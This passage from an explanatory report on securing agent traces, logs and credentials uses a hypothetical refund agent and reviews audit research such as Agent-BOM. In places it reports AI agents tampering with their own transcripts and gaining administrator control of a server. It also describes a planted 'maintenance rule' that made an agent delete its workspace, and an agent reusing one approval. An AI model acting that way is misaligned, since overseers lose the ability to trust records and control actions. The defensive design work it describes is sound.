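The shop can also use separate identities for reading and changing. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, an API key needs a particular permission to export traces from OpenAI's hosted service for running agents, and the customer's organisation must have export enabled. The shop could give its analysts a key that only has permission to read traces. In LangWatch, an observability platform, everyone on a project can see cost, timing and status, but people outside a chosen audience see a placeholder instead of the content. These controls add administrative work, and an engineer sometimes has to wake a colleague at night to read one conversation.

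Separating the two identities achieves little if the records contain credentials, since Cursor's attacker started with a read-only key. Short-lived credentials deal with this directly. In place of one permanent payment key, a token service could issue a new token for each refund, valid for one order and for ten minutes. In the earlier calculation, the shop's redaction missed one credential every two days. If each works for ten minutes, the average number of working credentials in the store at any moment is

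0.5 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.0035

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. A thief who copied the store would have about one chance in 300 of finding a live token, however long the shop kept its traces. The sum doesn't cover a password that a customer pastes into the chat. The token service also needs a lasting credential of its own, which becomes the one worth stealing, and refunds stop whenever the service does.

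Under two-person approval, software holds any edit that changes live behaviour, such as one to the prompt, the refund limit or a steering setting, until a second person has approved the exact text. Software has to enforce this because people can bypass a review process, as someone did at xAI to change Grok's instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests recording a hash of each instruction file as the scaffold loads it and comparing the hashes. The shop's scaffold could also refuse any prompt whose hash is not on the approved list, whoever put it there.

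An agent can also use one approval more than once. Suppose staff approve a £250 refund, the connection drops, and the agent tries again. The scaffold may issue a new single-use token for the second attempt, so the customer gets £500 on one approval. The paper proposes storing a count of how often the agent has used each approval outside the prompt, where a retry cannot erase it.

Requiring two people to approve edits delays urgent repairs, and reviewers who see fifty harmless edits a week may stop reading them. A stop control should be exempt, so that one person can halt the refund agent immediately and a second is needed only to restart it.

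### Keeping secrets out of the record

Redaction at capture can work by position or by pattern. To redact by position, the recorder in the kettle trace could always drop the payment key's field and the authorisation header, whatever they contain. This removes keys of any format, but only from those fields. In free text such as the complaint, software has to redact by pattern, searching for strings that look like secrets.

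OpenTelemetry's conventions allow for both. A developer can attach a function that receives the instructions, inputs and outputs before the tracing software writes them, and the trace should then contain whatever the function returns. LangWatch searches for secrets by default, but on its own servers as the traces arrive. This keeps a detected key out of the trace store, but LangWatch has already received it. Langfuse lets customers decide whether to set up masking, as its *Managing Personal Data* explains.

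The delay from searching text can be small. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that AEGIS, a research tool that scans an agent's tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. A customer waiting six seconds for a refund would not notice that. The greater drawback is that redaction will occasionally remove text that an investigation needs.

The shop can also keep most text out of the trace. The trace holds identifiers, a hash of each message and a pointer to the full text in a separate store, which has its own logins and keeps the text for less time. But an ordinary hash does little to protect short or predictable text. If the shop has issued a million order numbers, a thief can hash all of them in seconds and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this, because nobody can compute it without a secret key that the shop keeps elsewhere.

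Hashes remain useful after the text is deleted. If the customer who complains of an insult on day 20 saved an exact copy of the chat, the shop can hash it and compare the result with the stored hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. If she didn't save one, nobody can recover the text from the hash.

The OpenTelemetry standard does not yet specify how a trace should refer to text in a separate store. Each company has to invent its own pointers, and its tools may not be able to follow another company's.

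### Logs that an agent cannot rewrite

An append-only log accepts new records but no edits or deletions. The agent should have no credential for the machine that holds it, since agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with their own transcripts in 2026. To make tampering by anyone else visible, the logging software can chain the records together:

hash of record 5 = H(content of record 5, hash of record 4)

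Here H computes the hash. Someone who edits record 3 changes its hash, which no longer matches the one used in record 4, and correcting record 4 breaks record 5. An intruder who controls the whole store can still recalculate every hash from record 3 onwards. The shop can catch this by copying the newest hash to a separate account every hour, because the recalculated chain will not match the copies.

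Chaining cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. To detect when logging stops, each service can write a test event every minute, and a separate system can alert staff when several fail to arrive. OpenAI's missing audit events show why each type of event needs its own check and why alerts need to travel by a different route from the log.

As a second check, the shop can compare its refund log with the payment company's statement. If the statement lists 212 refunds and the log lists 209, some refunds went unrecorded. Both checks produce some false alarms, which somebody has to investigate.

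Halting the agent whenever logging fails would stop it from paying out money unobserved, but it would also block legitimate refunds until logging is restored. A compromise is to let small refunds continue for an hour and hold larger ones for staff to review.

### Two designs for auditing agents

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a November 2026 paper by two researchers at Google, combines several of these ideas and measures their overhead. It focuses on what happens when a scaffold moves text. For instance, the scaffold may shorten a long conversation into a summary and lose the customer's instruction not to ship a replacement. It may also copy a sentence from a web page into the agent's long-term memory and drop the label marking it as coming from a stranger. Ordinary traces tend to record model responses and tool calls but not what happened to the text in between.

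The researchers defined eight such transfers and wrote a chained record for each, with the source of the text, a trust label, any approval, and hashes of the input and output. They then tested 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault, such as a reused approval or a summary that dropped a rule.

| What the system recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Origin of the fault correctly identified |
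|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

OpenTelemetry-style traces produced so many false alarms because they did not record approvals, so permitted actions looked the same as forbidden ones. The links between pieces of text contributed most to finding the origin; without them, the system found it in only 48.3% of faulty runs.

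These results probably make the design look better than it is, because the researchers planted the kinds of fault their records are designed to reveal and did not run the system on live production work. The overhead figures are easier to trust. Seven of the eight transfers took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record, and summarising took 81.6. A record averaged 524 bytes. If each refund needed ten records, the shop would add roughly 0.2 milliseconds to a 6.4-second refund and store about 26 megabytes a day, or under 10 gigabytes a year.

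The full text in its separate store takes more space, and agents that work by looking at a screen need much more, since keeping their original screenshots would take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers. Checking whether a summary preserved the customer's instructions also takes an extra model call, whose cost the researchers did not measure.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) focuses on making records easier to investigate. Its system, Agent-BOM, turns an agent's records into a graph. Some points represent lasting parts, such as tools and memories, and others represent passing states, such as a goal, a piece of reasoning or an action. Links show which points affected which others. An auditor starts from something suspicious, follows the links back to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks whether the path broke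 a rule.

Agent-BOM was tested on the assistant scaffold OpenClaw with four staged attacks, which together covered OWASP's ten main risks for agents. In one, an attacker disguised an order to delete files as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in its long-term memory, then read it in a later session and deleted its own workspace. A log of the later session alone would show the deletion but not its cause. Agent-BOM traced the deletion to the saved rule, and the rule to the attacker's original message.

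Agent-BOM reconstructed all four attacks, but Li and colleagues wrote its rules for the same ten categories they tested. They did not measure overhead or count false alarms on harmless runs. The graph also stores the content of messages and reasoning, so an intruder who reached it would get an organised record of everything the agent had read and done. The November design exposes less because its records mostly point to text stored elsewhere.

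Both papers assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the recording software or the log store. This is a large assumption, given that OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's servers in July 2026. Where the log is stored therefore matters more than how its records are formatted.

### What common tools record by default

Few companies build their own recorder, so much of what they store depends on the defaults of common tools. The table describes those defaults in late 2026. The row for Flue, a framework for building agents, covers agents that use Cloudflare's tracing.

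| Tool | Full text by default? | Where it goes | How long it stays | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | No | Wherever the developer chooses | Depends on that service | Depends on that service |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | OpenAI | No period in OpenAI's retention table | Users of the customer's trace dashboard |
| LangSmith | Yes, through its integrations | LangChain's cloud or the customer's servers | 14 days, or 400 after an upgrade | Workspace members, within any access policies |
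| Langfuse | Yes | Langfuse's cloud or the customer's servers | No automatic deletion unless the customer sets a period | Members with access to the project |
| Flue | Yes | Cloudflare's tracing | Depends on the tracing service | Users with access to the Cloudflare account |

According to OpenAI's *Tracing* guide, the OpenAI kit sends its traces to the company every few seconds, including recorded speech if the agent uses it. Tracing is unavailable to customers with zero data retention. Other developers who follow the shortest set of instructions send full conversations to OpenAI without deciding to. Cloudflare documents a similar default for Flue and a single setting that leaves the content out of traces.

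One guide to LangChain's hosted LangSmith service gives 400 days as the retention period, while others give 14 days with upgrades. Customers on the Enterprise plan can block the longer period for new traces, but this setting is off by default. If Langfuse customers run their own servers and their storage keeps old versions of files, Langfuse's deletion leaves those versions in place until someone removes them separately.

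Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* has OpenTelemetry in its name, but it records prompts and answers unless the developer turns this off. The OpenTelemetry conventions recommend leaving them out unless the developer opts in. Defaults can also change between versions. Sentry's Python kits before version 3.0 treated this text as personal data and left it out. Sentry now collects it by default, so a company could start storing conversations after a routine upgrade.

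Turning a recorder off may not be enough either. In August 2025, panilya reported in *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools* that OpenAI's setting for leaving out sensitive text did not apply to agents that other agents called as tools. *Sensitive data in logs* describes finding data in OpenAI's dashboard even after disabling tracing. The dashboard was probably showing a different record, because OpenAI's main interface for model responses separately stores them for at least 30 days by default. Another customer reported in *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data* that they could find no way to delete a trace recorded by mistake.

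These are individual complaints, and OpenAI may have fixed the faults since. Testing its own system is more reliable for the shop than relying on documentation. It can put a made-up key through a trial refund, then search every log, trace store and dashboard for that key.

### The refund agent under these designs

Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund agent. It removes the debug commands from the production version and requires a login for every tool its developers use. The refund tool enforces the £100 limit itself and accepts only tokens that expire after ten minutes. The recorder drops credential fields, searches the remaining text for secrets and writes chained event data to an account the agent can't reach. The shop keeps conversations in a second store for 14 days. Changing the prompt or the limit takes two people, but any manager can stop the agent.

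An intruder who steals an analyst's login now sees order numbers, amounts, times and hashes. The kettle refund appears as £39, approved and paid, with no address and no working key. To read the complaint, the intruder would also have to break into the conversation store. That would still be a serious breach, since the store holds about 70,000 conversations, many with names and addresses, but it would no longer lead directly to the shop's money.

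An outsider trying to take control has no debug command to call. An attacker who steals one manager's login can propose raising the limit to £10,000 but can't approve the change. Someone could still take £4,950 by persuading the agent to accept fifty false claims of £99, so the refund tool also needs a daily total above which staff must review claims.

Planted text now has little effect on payments. A customer can still claim in a complaint that staff have approved a £400 refund, but the refund tool checks the approval system's record and not the complaint. The second agent, which searches the logs for faults, gets a placeholder instead of the customer's words and has no tools that can change anything. Planted text can still fool a person who opens the full conversation.

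Halting the service is now the easiest attack. One stolen manager's login is enough, because requiring two people to approve a stop would be too slow in an emergency. The circuit breaker can count errors separately for each customer so that one account can't trip it alone, but an attacker with many accounts still might. The new controls can also fail. If the token service goes down, nobody gets a refund until staff start issuing them by hand. A shop can accept the risk of an afternoon's disruption in place of the risk of losing money and keys, but a hospital might not.

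The redesign needs little computing power, but it does need staff time, mainly to maintain permissions, approve edits and respond to alarms. A company with two engineers might reasonably start with the credentials, the debug logins and a shorter retention period, and add the rest later.

### Matching controls to past incidents

The table lists the control judged, in hindsight, most likely to have stopped each incident, assuming the company installed it correctly. Several of these companies had failed to install their existing controls correctly.

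| Incident | Control most likely to have stopped it | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, 2025 | Authentication on the local interface | Malware already on the developer's machine |
| SmythOS, 2026 | Authentication that no debugging header can skip | Stolen logins |
| SRLabs assistant, 2026 | A second login step on the console | A debug page showing the system prompt |
| Cursor, 2026 | Redaction at capture or short-lived credentials | Theft of the coding sessions themselves |
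| LiteLLM, 2026 | Redaction of whole header fields | Secrets typed into prompts |
| Grok, May 2025 | Two-person approval enforced by software | Harmful edits that two people approve |
| OpenAI's missing audit events, 2025–26 | An alarm for each type of event | A short gap before the alarm |
| Anthropic's test string | A test setting that requires the developer's credential | Ordinary refusals that stop an agent |
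| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | No single one; an automatic halt after an unresolved alert comes closest | Damage done before the alert |
| Claude Code source map, 2026 | None of these; removal before release | Little |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | None of these; removal of the lookup feature | Other flaws in the library |
| Athens wiretaps, 2004–05 | None of these reliably; removal of the unused feature | Taps that the intruders built from scratch |

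In the last three rows, protecting the hook better is no substitute for removing it. In Athens, for instance, the intruders altered the exchange software itself, so they could have falsified any log it kept.

### What gets past the controls

Software can find secrets only in forms it has been set up to recognise. LangWatch's built-in list includes keys from several cloud and AI companies, login tokens, private keys and database passwords. It would be unlikely to catch a type of gift voucher that the shop invented last week, or a customer's password typed as two ordinary words. Dropping whole fields helps when secrets are in known places. Some secrets in free text will always get through, so short retention and short-lived credentials matter even when redaction seems to work.

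The shop can't control the copies of its conversations that vendors keep. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a safety need requires it. Its hosted agents service keeps its working data until the customer deletes it and is not eligible for zero data retention. Even customers approved for zero data retention can lose it for a particular model. After written notice, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from business customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Even if a shop protects its own records perfectly, a breach at its provider could still expose its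 conversations.

Insiders are harder to stop because their access is valid. Two-person approval hinders one dishonest employee but not two who cooperate. A chained log reveals later edits, but an insider who controls the recorder can write a false entry from the start. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does not cover operators who can rewrite the store, and it treats both floods of junk events and actions taken through unrecorded channels as unsolved problems.

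An insider can also use retention settings to delete traces. On Langfuse, a project's owners and administrators can shorten the retention period to three days, and the platform then deletes older traces. The audit log survives, so investigators might learn that traces had existed but not what they contained. LangChain restricts the equivalent power more tightly on its Enterprise plan, where administering one workspace does not give someone access to the switch that blocks longer retention. A company could treat any shortening of retention as a change to live behaviour and require a second person to approve it.

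### Access for outside auditors

Auditors need to see records without creating another place where those records could leak. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for its own safety monitoring, but an auditor could work in a similar way to the version in which the customer stores the text. The auditor would run agreed checks on the shop's machines and ask for the full text only where a check fails. The shop would control the keys throughout and could refuse to hand over an embarrassing conversation, so the auditor would need a contract or a law that penalized refusal.

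Chained records can limit a company's ability to hide or replace evidence. The Agent Flight Recorder, a research system described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gathers records into a tree of hashes and can publish the top hash. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records. With such a tree, a company can prove to an auditor that one record was among a million by revealing only that record and about 20 hashes.

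The auditor should choose the records after the company has published the top hash. If the shop handles 35,000 refunds in a week and 1% of them are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a chance of about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of including at least one. The auditor would read fewer than one conversation in a hundred, and the shop could not quietly rewrite the chosen ones. A record that was false from the start would still pass, so the auditor should also compare a few with an outside source, such as the payment company's statement.

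Access to the most sensitive details can require the cooperation of two organisations. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a design for China's national agent-identity system that ties each agent to a legally responsible person but splits the link between two public agencies, so anyone who wants the name has to compel both. A company could similarly split the key to its conversation store between its auditor and its own security team, so that a thief who broke into only one of them could not read anything. This would delay an urgent investigation if either was slow to respond.
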